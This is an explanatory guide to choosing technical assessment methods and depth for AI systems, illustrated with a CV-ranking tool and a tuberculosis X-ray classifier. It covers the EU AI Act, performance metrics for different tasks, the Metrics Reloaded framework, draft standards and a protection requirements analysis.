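# Choosing Technical Assessment Methods for AI Systems and Setting the Depth of Assessment

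## What an assessor of an AI system has to decide

An assessor examines an AI system and judges whether it meets stated requirements. The assessor may work for the company that built the system, a customer, a consultancy, a public authority or a university. Practitioners also speak of audits, evaluations, assurance and conformity assessment. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that people use such words interchangeably and lose sight of what a given exercise is for. The practice is older than AI. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces it through financial accounting and workplace safety, and describes it as a structured process for comparing an entity's past or present behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms.

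Suppose an employer receives several hundred applications for one post and uses an AI system to rank the applicants. Software extracts each applicant's skills, education and work history from the CV, and a model compares them with the job description and with records of earlier hiring. The recruiter sees a score for every applicant and a list of the top five, and may override the list. *Employment*, the European Commission's set of worked examples for the EU's AI law, discusses a very similar tool. It points out that the scores remain a primary input even where recruiters make the final decision, and that a low rank could exclude applicants of one gender or applicants with disabilities.

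An assessor of an AI system has to decide what to assess, which properties matter, which methods can test them, and how deep the assessment should go.

### The four decisions

**What exactly to assess.** The model is a mathematical function with parameters fitted to data during training. In the ranking tool, it takes an applicant's details and a job description and returns a number. The AI system is the deployed whole, which also includes the software that parses the CVs, the database, the screen, the cut-off after fifth place and the recruiter. An assessor who tests only the model will miss problems elsewhere in the system, such as a parser that drops the right-hand column of a two-column CV or recruiters who never scroll past the fifth name. An assessor who tests only the whole system may see that something goes wrong without finding out where.

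The object of assessment also includes the system's purpose. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. (The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An employer who uses the system is a deployer.) The same article defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so an assessor can't judge whether a system works until its purpose has been written down. The purpose also affects how the Act classifies a system, and the same language model could be used in all three of the following examples from the Commission. Software that ranks candidates for a recruiter is high-risk. Software that ranks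 vacancies for a candidate, and shows the result to nobody else, falls outside that category, and software that only organises CV information in a searchable database qualifies for an exemption.

An assessor also has to decide which version of the system to examine. Providers retrain models and change the software around them, so an assessment of one release may not hold for a later one. Bogen therefore asks assessors to disclose which version they examined.

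An assessor has to decide which properties of the system to examine, such as accuracy, robustness, fairness or security. The choice depends on how the system is used. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) contrasts the automated analysis of job applications with image recognition that checks the quality of car bodies. Fairness between women and men is central when a system ranks applicants but does not apply when it inspects car bodies.

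The name of a property, such as "fairness", is too vague to test, so the assessor has to make it more precise by choosing a criterion, a metric and a threshold. The criterion is what the property requires in the case at hand, for example that the system shortlists women and men at similar rates. The metric is a quantity, computed from tests or data, that stands for the property. In this example, it could be the shortlisting rate of women divided by that of men. The threshold is the value the metric must reach for the system to pass.

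Suppose that 200 women and 300 men apply for jobs, and the system shortlists 30 of the women and 60 of the men. The selection rates are 15% and 20%, and their ratio is 0.75, so the system fails if the threshold is 0.8. The same shortlist would pass if the assessor had measured the difference between the rates and allowed a gap of up to ten percentage points, because the gap is only five. The criterion of equal rates is also open to dispute, since equal rates could hide a disadvantage if the women in this pool had more relevant experience than the men. The order of work matters too, because an assessor who has already seen a ratio of 0.75 can easily find reasons for a threshold of 0.7. Bogen recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range before they run the test.

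**Which test methods can examine them.** A test method is a defined procedure for collecting and evaluating evidence about a property. For the ranking tool, the assessor could compute shortlisting rates from the system's logs or read the provider's records on the choice of training data. The assessor could also adapt a method from social science. Mökander recounts an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that were similar except for white-sounding or black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. An assessor can test software in much the same way by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and comparing the scores. This isolates the effect of the name, which is hard to do from logs. It does not detect a disadvantage caused by something both CVs share, such as a career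 break to look after children.

The right method depends on the question. Bogen makes this point about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs or expose weaknesses. An organisation looking for unforeseen harms needs a broad group of testers who can test freely in realistic situations, but one checking whether a known safeguard holds may do better with specialists who follow fixed definitions and protocols. Some methods do not involve running the system. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's governance and quality management, and argues that effective auditing needs both.

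The assessor has to decide the depth of assessment, which is how thoroughly to examine a property in terms of access, coverage, amount of testing and independence. With the paired CVs, the assessor might try twenty pairs for one vacancy or several thousand across many occupations, and might test through the recruiter's screen or directly on the model. A shallower assessment might consist of reading the provider's own account of such a test. Time, money and the provider's willingness to help all limit the depth. Mökander notes that safety auditors depend on the cooperation of the firms they audit and often struggle to obtain evidence. He expects the same problem with AI, where intellectual property rights and privacy law restrict access.

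Two assessors can thus reach the same verdict on the same tool after very different amounts of work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes to address this through reporting. Each evaluation would come with an account that states and justifies the auditor's identity, the scope, the methodology, the access to resources, the integrity of the process and the review arrangements.

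### Who assesses, and with what interest

In product certification, a first-party assessment is done by the product's provider, a second-party assessment by a customer or another body with an interest in using the product, and a third-party assessment by a body independent of both. Some writers on AI use these terms differently. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call an outside auditor "second party" if it has a contract with the audited company and "third party" if it does not, though they concede that the line is not always clear in practice. Because usage varies, readers should check who paid for an audit described as "third-party".

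The provider of the ranking tool knows it best. Its engineers have the training data, the code and the error reports, and they can repair what they find. The provider also has a reputation to protect, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists reducing reputational risk among the aims of internal audits, along with quality assurance and compliance with outside rules. But the provider wants to sell the tool, and an employee who reports a serious fault may delay a colleague's launch. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observes in *independent evaluations*, part of a report on AI accountability, that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. The agency does not conclude that providers should disclose all their internal work, since outside scrutiny may discourage rigorous self-examination. However,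 according to *Can AI be Auditable?*, outsiders put little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely communicate the results.

An employer has good reason to want a tool that works on its own applicants, and it can refuse to buy one that does not. Groves and colleagues therefore regard procurement as a meaningful source of leverage. But the employer often cannot see the model's inner workings, and its interests differ from those of the applicants. It may be satisfied with a tool that saves recruiters two days a week but overlooks some good candidates. After the purchase, the employer has another reason to be reluctant to assess the tool, because evidence of a biased ranking is also evidence about its own recent hiring.

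Independent assessors do not sell the system they assess, but they often have an interest in keeping a client. Where providers choose and pay their auditors, a strict firm may lose business to a more lenient one. One commenter cited in NTIA's *required evaluations* expects market incentives, if they have any effect, to favour lax audits. Researchers and campaigners who work without a contract avoid this pressure, but they have more to gain from finding a striking fault than from a clean result, and they usually have less access than a contracted firm. Mökander observes that activist researchers tend to conduct adversarial audits to expose injustice, while commercial auditors aim to reassure. Independent assessors are also scarce. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the country's AI assurance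 market at over 524, of which third-party firms are a relatively small part.

Bogen points out that a highly specific test with very little independence may still produce findings people can act on, and that no single degree of independence serves every goal. The provider's engineers may be the best people to find a fault in the ranking tool's parser, but the least able to convince a rejected applicant that the ranking was fair.

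### Why ordinary software testing does not settle the matter

Established software testing methods are enough for some parts of the ranking tool. The parser, the database and the login page follow rules that programmers wrote, so a tester can compare each with its specification. In a payroll program, for example, the tax tables fix the correct deduction for every salary. The program applies one formula within each tax band, so testing a few salaries from the band and the values at its edges gives good grounds for trusting the rest.

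The ranking model offers no such grounds. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, AI systems differ from conventional software because their behaviour comes from large volumes of data rather than fixed programmed rules. A training procedure, not a programmer, determined how much a second language adds to an applicant's score. It adjusted the model's parameters until the scores agreed well enough with past examples. If past recruiters passed over women, the procedure may reproduce that pattern even if every line of code is correct.

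AI systems often have no full specification. For a system that ranks job applicants, the specification may be only "Put the best candidates first", which gives a tester little to check against. Two experienced recruiters may disagree about whether five years in a small firm outweigh two in a large one, and no document settles who is right. To mark an output as wrong, the tester needs ground truth, meaning the correct answers to compare it with. Records of earlier hiring do not fully supply these answers, because they contain earlier recruiters' decisions but no information about how well the rejected applicants would have done.

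Even a good result holds only for the data tested. Developers normally divide their data, and *Article 3* of the AI Act distinguishes training data, used to fit the parameters, from validation data, used to tune the model and the learning process, and testing data, used to check the expected performance independently. Keeping the testing data separate helps developers catch a model that does well only on its training examples, but does not show how the model will perform when circumstances change. If the tool performs well on 1,000 held-out applications for office jobs in Madrid, that is weak evidence of how it will perform on applications from nurses in Warsaw, or on applications for the same office jobs two years later, when more applicants write their CVs with a chatbot.

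The assessor also cannot assume that inputs close to the tested ones are safe, as the payroll program's tester could within a tax band. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians because of noise in the image. A statement that a learned model passed a test is incomplete without a description of the inputs the test covered.

### The EU AI Act

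The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In its overview, *AI Act*, the European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk, from practices that the law prohibits down to systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk systems are those that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product legislation listed in Annex I, or because its intended use appears in *Annex III*. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a) covers recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance,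 technical documentation and logging. These duties were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The ranking tool is thus a high-risk system whose provider still has a year before the duties begin. If the provider lawfully puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply to it only after a significant change to its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The law will not require an outside assessor. Among the uses in Annex III, the 2026 regulation currently involves notified bodies, the officially designated outside assessors, only for biometric systems. Verma and colleagues give a broader account, which includes hiring systems among those that notified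 bodies evaluate.

Official technical standards could settle some of the remaining choices for the provider, because the law presumes that a system that conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the standards the Commission requested has been published. It covers quality management in the provider's organisation, and the others are still being developed. For now, whoever assesses the ranking tool has to choose most of the metrics, thresholds and test methods without an official standard.

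## How the system's task determines what can be measured

To describe an AI system's task, an assessor states what goes in, what comes out and what counts as an error. The ranking tool takes applications and a job description and returns an ordered list, and it makes an error when it places an unsuitable applicant above a suitable one. This description limits the choice of metrics. An assessor can count the correct answers of a system that sorts payments into "fraud" and "no fraud". A system that predicts house prices is almost never exactly right, so the assessor has to measure how far off its predictions are.

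CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft standard for computer vision from two of Europe's official standards organisations, is organised by task, on the grounds that the task determines how to evaluate a type of processing, whatever the use case or exact data. Precision and recall, for example, work for classification but do not apply to software that fills in missing parts of an image. They apply to object detection only after the assessor has chosen a procedure for matching predicted boxes with true ones.

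| Task | Example of input and output | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A card payment; the label "fraud" or "no fraud" | A wrong label |
| Regression | A flat's size, age and address; a price | The gap between the predicted price and the sale price |
| Object detection | A street photo; a box around each pedestrian | A missed pedestrian, a box around something else, or two boxes around one person |
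| Segmentation | A medical scan; a label for every pixel, such as "tumour" or "not tumour" | Wrongly labelled pixels or a misplaced outline |
| Ranking | Applications and a job description; an ordered list | An unsuitable applicant above a suitable one |

### Classification

With two classes, every answer falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a fraudulent payment that the system flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an honest payment that the system flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it lets through. The usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

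- Sensitivity, also called recall, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of all fraud that the system flags.
- Specificity is TN / (TN + FP), the share of honest payments that it lets through.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged payments that really are fraud.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and it can mislead badly when one class is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. A model that always answers "no fraud" is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99%, but its sensitivity is zero. Its precision is 0 divided by 0, which has no value, and the CEN-CENELEC draft requires software that computes metrics to guard against such cases. A second model flags 280 payments, of which 80 are fraudulent. It finds 80% of the fraud with a specificity of 98% and a precision of 29%. Its accuracy is only 97.8%, lower than that of the model that finds nothing.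 (How many false alarms a bank should accept for each fraud it catches depends on the application.)

Most classifiers compute a score and then apply a cut-off, and moving the cut-off changes all of these values. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures performance across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing metrics for biomedical images, recommends AUROC as the default for image classification, alongside metrics at a fixed cut-off.

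They also recommend checking calibration, or whether a model's scores match real frequencies. Of the payments that a calibrated model rates as 30% likely to be fraud, about 30% are fraud. To compute the expected calibration error, evaluators sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. A low error does not make a classifier useful. If 1% of payments are fraud, a model that labels every payment legitimate with 99% confidence has a calibration error of zero but never finds fraud.

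### Regression

For a system that predicts a number, the simplest metric is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between prediction and truth. The root mean square error squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large errors more weight. If a system misprices ten flats by €10,000 each, both metrics come to €10,000. If it prices nine flats perfectly and misses the tenth by €100,000, the mean absolute error is still €10,000, but the root mean square error is about €31,600. To choose between the metrics, the assessor has to decide whether one error of €100,000 is worse than ten of €10,000.

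The absolute relative error divides the size of each error by the true value before averaging. When a camera system estimates distances, an error of two metres counts as 50% for an object four metres away and 2% for one a hundred metres away. According to CEN-CENELEC, this metric is appropriate when larger errors are tolerable at long range.

The Pearson correlation coefficient can be misleading because it measures only how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line. If a system prices every flat at half its sale price, the correlation is still 1.

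### Object detection and segmentation

A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with the true one, so the assessor has to decide how much overlap is enough. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU). For a predicted region A and a true region B, it is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a detector draws a 10 by 10 pixel box around a pedestrian, three pixels to the right of a true box of the same size. The boxes share 70 pixels and together cover 130, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.54. At the common matching threshold of 0.5, the pedestrian counts as found, but at 0.6 the same box counts as one false positive and one missed person. Readers therefore need to know the matching threshold to interpret a detection score.

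Once the boxes are matched, sensitivity and precision work as before. If a detector draws 48 boxes in photos with 50 pedestrians and 40 of them match, its sensitivity is 80% and its precision is 83%. Specificity and accuracy are misleading here because they need a count of true negatives, and nobody can count the places in a photo where the detector rightly drew no box. Maier-Hein and colleagues call accuracy, specificity and AUROC invalid for object detection for this reason.

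Segmentation does have true negatives, usually far too many of them. If a tumour covers 100 pixels of an image with a million, a system that marks nothing labels 99.99% of the pixels correctly. The Dice coefficient avoids this by ignoring the background:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If a tumour covers 100 pixels and the system marks 100 pixels, 80 of them in the tumour, the Dice coefficient is 0.8 and the IoU is 0.67. The two metrics always rank two results for the same image the same way, and Maier-Hein and colleagues consider the choice between them mostly a matter of preference.

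A high overlap score can hide missed objects. Suppose a scan contains one lesion of 1,000 pixels and ten lesions of 10 pixels each, and the system outlines the large one perfectly and misses the rest. The Dice coefficient is 0.95, even though the system found only one of the eleven lesions. Very small objects cause the opposite problem. A one-pixel shift lowers the Dice coefficient to 0.95 for a 20-by-20 square but to 0.5 for a 2-by-2 square.

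### Ranking

Few people read a whole ranked list, so the usual metrics cover the top of it. Precision@K is the share of the first K items that are suitable, and Recall@K is the share of all suitable items that appear among those K. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on language processing from Germany's standards institute, DIN, assigns both metrics to ranking tasks.

For the ranking tool, K is five, because the recruiter sees five names. Suppose that 20 of 300 applicants are suitable, and the tool puts five unsuitable applicants first, then all 20 suitable ones, then everyone else. Precision@5 is zero, but AUROC is 0.98, because every suitable applicant ranks above 275 of the 280 unsuitable ones. A provider could therefore truthfully report a high AUROC for a tool that shows the recruiter no suitable applicants. Precision@5 also has limitations, because it does not reflect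 the order of the five names and cannot exceed 60% if only three applicants are suitable.

### When the correct answers are disputed, late or missing

All of these metrics compare outputs with ground truth, which is often incomplete. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, sorts evaluations partly by what evaluators compare outputs with: an objective answer, a rubric, people's subjective judgement, or nothing. An assessor of a system with one fixed task encounters a similar range of cases.

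Some tasks have exact labels. An assessor can compare the output of text-recognition software with the known text of a printed page, or a system's estimate of a flat's price with the price it sold for. The assessor can then use every metric for the task, and the main remaining question is how closely the test data resemble the data the system processes in use.

Experts may disagree about the correct label, as when two radiologists outline the same tumour differently. Before scoring the system, the assessor can have several experts label the same cases independently and measure their agreement. Raw agreement overstates their consistency when one label is common. If two inspectors each reject 10% of parts and agree on 90% of all parts, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance,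 here 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The assessor can then check whether the system agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another, and report separately on the cases where the experts were unanimous. For imprecise outlines, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend the normalized surface distance, which treats two boundaries as matching wherever they lie within a chosen tolerance.

For some tasks, the correct label becomes known only long after the system's decision. A cardholder may dispute a payment weeks after the system approved it, and a borrower may default after years. The assessor can run the current version on older cases whose outcomes are now known, although fraudsters may have changed their methods since. The assessor can also compare new inputs with the data behind the earlier results. For images, the CEN-CENELEC draft includes the Fréchet inception distance, which compares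 the statistical distribution of image features in two datasets and does not need labels. A large distance between training data and operational data is a warning that the earlier results may no longer hold, but it does not give an error rate.

A system's own decisions can prevent some labels from ever being collected. A bank does not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an employer does not learn how rejected applicants would have performed. The measured error rate then covers only the accepted cases. A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and track their repayments, though some of those loans would not be repaid.

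When the inputs have no labels, the assessor can still run a second system on them, such as an earlier version, a competitor's product or a simple rule. Suppose that two fraud classifiers disagree on 600 of 5,000 payments, or 12%. Each payment has only one correct label, so one of the classifiers is wrong each time they disagree. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 12%, and at least one of them has an error rate of 6% or more. If experts label those 600 payments, they can tell which classifier is more accurate, because the two give identical answers on all the others. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, since two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

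Metamorphic tests check whether outputs change as expected when inputs change. Changing the order in which applications enter the ranking tool should not affect the scores, and adding a qualification that the job description asks for should not lower the applicant's score. Comparing the paired CVs that differ only in the name is also a metamorphic test. Each violation reveals a fault, even if nobody knows the correct score. But a tool that gives every applicant the same score passes all of these tests. The expected relation can also be wrong, as when a tester assumes that more experience never lowers a score but the vacancy is for a trainee.

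### Metrics Reloaded

Choosing metrics by task requires judgement, and researchers often copy the choice from earlier papers. Maier-Hein and colleagues argue that poor habits in biomedical image analysis have spread this way from one generation of scientists to the next. *Metrics Reloaded* (*Nature Methods*, 2024) attempts to replace habit with an explicit procedure for choosing metrics.

The work began with a workshop in December 2020 and used a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds and revise their proposals after seeing the group's responses. A consortium of 73 experts took part in five international workshops and nine surveys. The organisers also collected examples of misleading metrics through social media, and 156 researchers contributed in all. The result is a main flowchart with nine subsidiary decision trees. Each of the ten components needed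 more than 75% agreement, and none drew more than 7% disagreement in the final round.

A user starts with a "problem fingerprint", a structured list of the facts that affect the choice of metric. It records the type of task first: classifying whole images, detecting objects, segmenting an image, or segmenting each object separately. Next comes what matters to the user, such as exact boundaries or the centres of objects. The list also describes the structures in the images (their size and shape), the dataset (how common each class is, how reliable the labels are) and the algorithm's output (for example, whether it includes scores). Maier-Hein and colleagues deliberately leave out the training method. Developers often train a segmentation model to maximise the Dice coefficient, but Maier-Hein and colleagues do not accept this as a reason to assess it with the same metric.

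One of the consortium's example problems is finding multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. A neurologist who wants to know how many lesions there are, and where, has an object detection problem, even if the algorithm labels pixels. The lesions can be small, which is a reason to lower the overlap required for a match. If the algorithm gives each lesion a score, the flowchart leads to both a metric at a fixed cut-off and one that covers many cut-offs, such as average precision. Some scans may contain no lesions, so the user also has to decide how to handle those scans when averaging.

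The procedure addresses three kinds of failure. Researchers sometimes treat a detection problem as segmentation, and a high Dice coefficient then hides missed lesions, as in the scan with eleven lesions. They may identify the type of task correctly but choose a metric that does not fit the data, such as the Dice coefficient for structures a few pixels wide. They may also choose a suitable metric but apply it badly. For example, if a system averages 0.95 on 900 images from one hospital and 0.60 on 100 images from another, the average over all images is 0.92, which hides the poor results at the second hospital.

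The evidence for the framework is mainly agreement among experts. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no quantitative way to show that one set of metrics is better than another, so they relied on consensus, public feedback and worked examples. This gives good reason to think that the flowchart avoids known mistakes, but it does not establish that hospitals that follow it buy better systems.

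The consortium also released code for all its metrics in MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier‐Hein, 2025) argued again for the framework. It stated that most newly developed medical AI methods never reach clinical practice, and attributed this largely to flaws in validation. The framework covers only tasks in which the system assigns categories. A companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, left regression and image registration (the alignment of two images) for later work. The CEN-CENELEC draft covers registration and regression-like tasks such as estimating depth.

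### Measurement standards for each task

Standards bodies have divided performance measurement in a similar way. The international organisations ISO and IEC cover general machine-learning tasks under the number 4213. The published version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), covers only classification. Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), adds regression, recommendation and clustering, which means grouping similar items without predefined labels. The replacement became a Draft International Standard on 29 May 2026 and then went to ISO/IEC members for enquiry, when they comment and vote.

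The CEN-CENELEC draft for computer vision, prEN 18281, defines some 40 metrics and assigns them to tasks from object localisation to video generation. A companion draft, prEN 18288, describes the tasks. The public enquiry on prEN 18281 ran from 27 March to 26 May 2026. The draft refers readers to clauses of the new edition of ISO/IEC 4213 for precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), so it depends partly on an international standard that is also unfinished.

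The language-processing draft, ISO/IEC 23282, covers tasks such as translation, summarisation and speech recognition, and includes protocols for human evaluation as well as automated metrics. DIN held a public enquiry on it from 4 September to 4 November 2026. A separate ISO/IEC report, *Overview of AI tasks and functionalities related to natural language processing*, is at the earlier committee-draft stage and compares competing names for the same language tasks.

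These documents are behind the European standards bodies' own schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced measures to make the standards supporting the AI Act available by the last quarter of 2026. An assessor can already use the formulas in the drafts, but the texts may still change and do not yet carry the presumption of conformity.

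ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is instead organised around testing techniques, including some from ordinary software testing, and explains how to use AI metrics with them. An assessor may need it as well as a document that defines metrics, since a formula for sensitivity does not determine which cases to test.

### Systems with the same task can need different tests

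Maier-Hein and colleagues give the example of two segmentation systems that could run on identical neural networks. One outlines tumours for radiotherapy and the other outlines cells so that software can track their movement. Suppose each system draws a circle with a radius of 12 pixels, centred on an object with a radius of 10. The Dice coefficient is 0.82 in both cases. The software can still track the cell perfectly because the centre is correct, but the radiotherapy plan covers an area 44% larger than the tumour, and the excess is healthy tissue. An assessor should therefore measure the distance between the predicted and true centres for the cells, and boundary accuracy for the tumours.

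Very different applications can also call for almost the same metrics. The framework makes nearly identical recommendations for segmenting a liver in a CT scan and an embryo under a microscope, because each task involves a single object that is large relative to the pixel size.

A deployed system may also combine several tasks, as the ranking tool does with its parser and model. The CEN-CENELEC draft therefore distinguishes component evaluation from system evaluation. A parser that reads 98% of the fields correctly may still make the shortlist badly wrong if most of the fields it misreads are professional licences.

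Task metrics leave out much of what an assessor may need to examine. An assessor can use Precision@5 both for software that ranks candidates for a recruiter and for software that ranks vacancies for a candidate. Only the recruiter's tool determines which people an employer sees, so its assessor also needs to compare results for women and men, and for applicants with and without disabilities.

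## How the application area determines which properties matter

The application area of an AI system is the setting in which people use its output. An assessor can describe it by the users, the affected people, the operating conditions, the consequences of an error and the applicable law. Recruiters use the ranking tool, and its rankings affect applicants. Its operating conditions include the languages and layouts of the CVs and the number received for each vacancy. An error can deprive an applicant of a job and the employer of a good employee. The applicable law includes the AI Act, data protection law and the rules against discrimination in hiring. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI systems* (2022) also lists how widely the system is deployed and whether people can opt out or seek redress. A low rank does less harm if the applicant can ask for a human review.

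Facts about the application area do not follow from the system's task. Poretschkin and colleagues ask about the two separately in the questionnaire that opens their assessment. The provider first states what problem the system solves and what its inputs and outputs are, then answers separate questions about the surrounding system, the role of humans in operating it, and the legal and economic requirements. The provider also has to name other settings in which someone might use the system, and settings in which nobody should.

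Machine translation shows how the application area affects a threshold. The BLEU score compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German standardisation roadmap that recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters, where the stakes are higher. For medical letters, though, a higher threshold may not be enough. BLEU scores depend on matching words, so a translation that drops the "no" from "no known allergies" can still score well. An assessor should therefore also count errors in negations, doses and drug names.

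### One classifier in two settings

Suppose a classifier looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A specialist clinic uses it on patients with symptoms, 20% of whom have the disease. A screening programme uses it on the general population of a district, where 1% do. The share of cases that are positive is called the prevalence. For every 10,000 people, the results are as follows:

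| | Clinic (prevalence 20%) | Screening (prevalence 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are correct (precision) | 82% | 15% |
| Share of cleared people who have the disease | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

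The same classifier, with a false-alarm rate of just 5%, produces far more false alarms than correct ones in the screening programme because healthy people greatly outnumber ill ones there.

The assessor should therefore apply the main threshold to a different property in each setting. In the clinic, it should apply to sensitivity, because most alarms are correct and the 200 missed patients are the greater worry. Raising sensitivity to 95% would halve the number of missed patients. In the screening programme, it should apply to precision at a prevalence of 1%, or to the specificity needed to reach that precision. If at least half of the alarms must be correct and sensitivity stays at 90%, specificity has to rise to about 99.1%. To match the clinic's precision of 82%, it has to reach 99.8%.

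The precision a system needs depends on what happens after an alarm. If a radiologist only looks at the image again, 585 alarms among 10,000 people may be a tolerable workload. If each alarm leads to months of medication with side effects, a precision of 15% is unacceptable.

The application area also affects where to set the classifier's cut-off. Suppose a stricter cut-off gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. In the screening programme, it avoids 396 false alarms and misses ten more cases, so it is better unless a missed case is at least 40 times as bad as a false alarm. In the clinic, it avoids 320 false alarms but misses 200 more cases, so it is better only if a missed case is less than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Few doctors would accept that weighting for tuberculosis.

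The precision in a provider's test report can be misleading. The original classifier has a precision of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy people, but neither the clinic nor the screening programme would get that precision. An assessor should ask for sensitivity and specificity and use them to calculate the precision at the expected prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between the two settings. Patients who come to a clinic with symptoms often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray, so sensitivity may be lower in the screening programme. The assessor therefore needs test images from people like those the programme will screen.

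### The protection requirements analysis

The X-ray example assumes that classification errors matter, but an assessor also needs a way to decide which other properties to examine. Poretschkin and colleagues, most of them from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, provide one in their guideline, the AI Assessment Catalog. They adapted it from IT-Grundschutz, the German government's method for basic IT security.

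The catalogue divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the assessor asks what damage could follow if the system malfunctioned or breached a requirement, and rates the protection requirement as low, medium or high. Damage includes injury, loss of property and violations of personal rights, as well as indirect losses such as harm to a company's reputation.

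Under the catalogue, the fairness requirement is high if the system controls access to essential services or makes decisions with a wide-ranging impact on personal rights, as with visas, university admission and automated lending. It is medium if the output relates to a person but has no significant effect on their rights, as with speech recognition or software that suggests whom to tag in a photo. It is low only if the system processes no personal data about characteristics such as age, gender or disability, and its output does not feed into decisions that affect people's rights or options, as with software that predicts machine failures.

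An assessor might rate the ranking tool and a camera system that inspects car bodies as follows:

| Dimension | Ranking tool | Car-body inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | High: it influences who gets a job | Low: it does not judge people |
| Autonomy and control | High: recruiters may simply accept the top five | Medium: workers must be able to overrule a rejection |
| Transparency | High: applicants may want to contest a low rank | Medium: engineers must be able to trace faults |
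| Reliability | High: a wrong score can exclude a suitable applicant | Medium for paint, high for welds that protect passengers |
| Safety and security | Medium: applicants may hide text in a CV to raise their score | Medium for paint, high for the same welds |
| Data protection | High: CVs contain personal data | Medium: images may reveal an unreleased model |

The catalogue's data protection dimension, in the last row, also covers trade secrets, which an assessor might overlook when a camera never photographs people.

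Reliability is the only dimension that can't receive a low rating. A low rating would mean that a malfunction posed no risk of noticeable financial loss, and Poretschkin and colleagues argue that the owner could then replace the system with one that produces random outputs. They add that a system needs a minimum level of functionality before anyone can meaningfully assess it on the other dimensions. For example, a ranking tool that scores applicants at random would treat women and men alike on average, but no employer would have a reason to use it.

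The assessor can skip any dimension with a low rating, after writing down the reasons. The others divide into risk areas, 19 in all. Fairness has two, one for unfair behaviour that the system learns during development and one for changes after it enters service. Within each risk area, the analysis continues in four steps, which look like this for fairness in the ranking tool:

1. The assessor analyses the risks. This means identifying the groups that the tool could disadvantage, starting with those in German equal treatment law, and deciding which differences in treatment are justified. In the catalogue's example from insurance, a premium that depends on age could be appropriate, while a car insurance premium that depends on gender is undesirable.
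2. The assessor sets an objective, such as similar chances for equally qualified women and men.
3. The assessor chooses criteria, with a metric and a target range where possible. A criterion might be that the shortlisting rates of equally qualified women and men have a ratio of at least 0.8.
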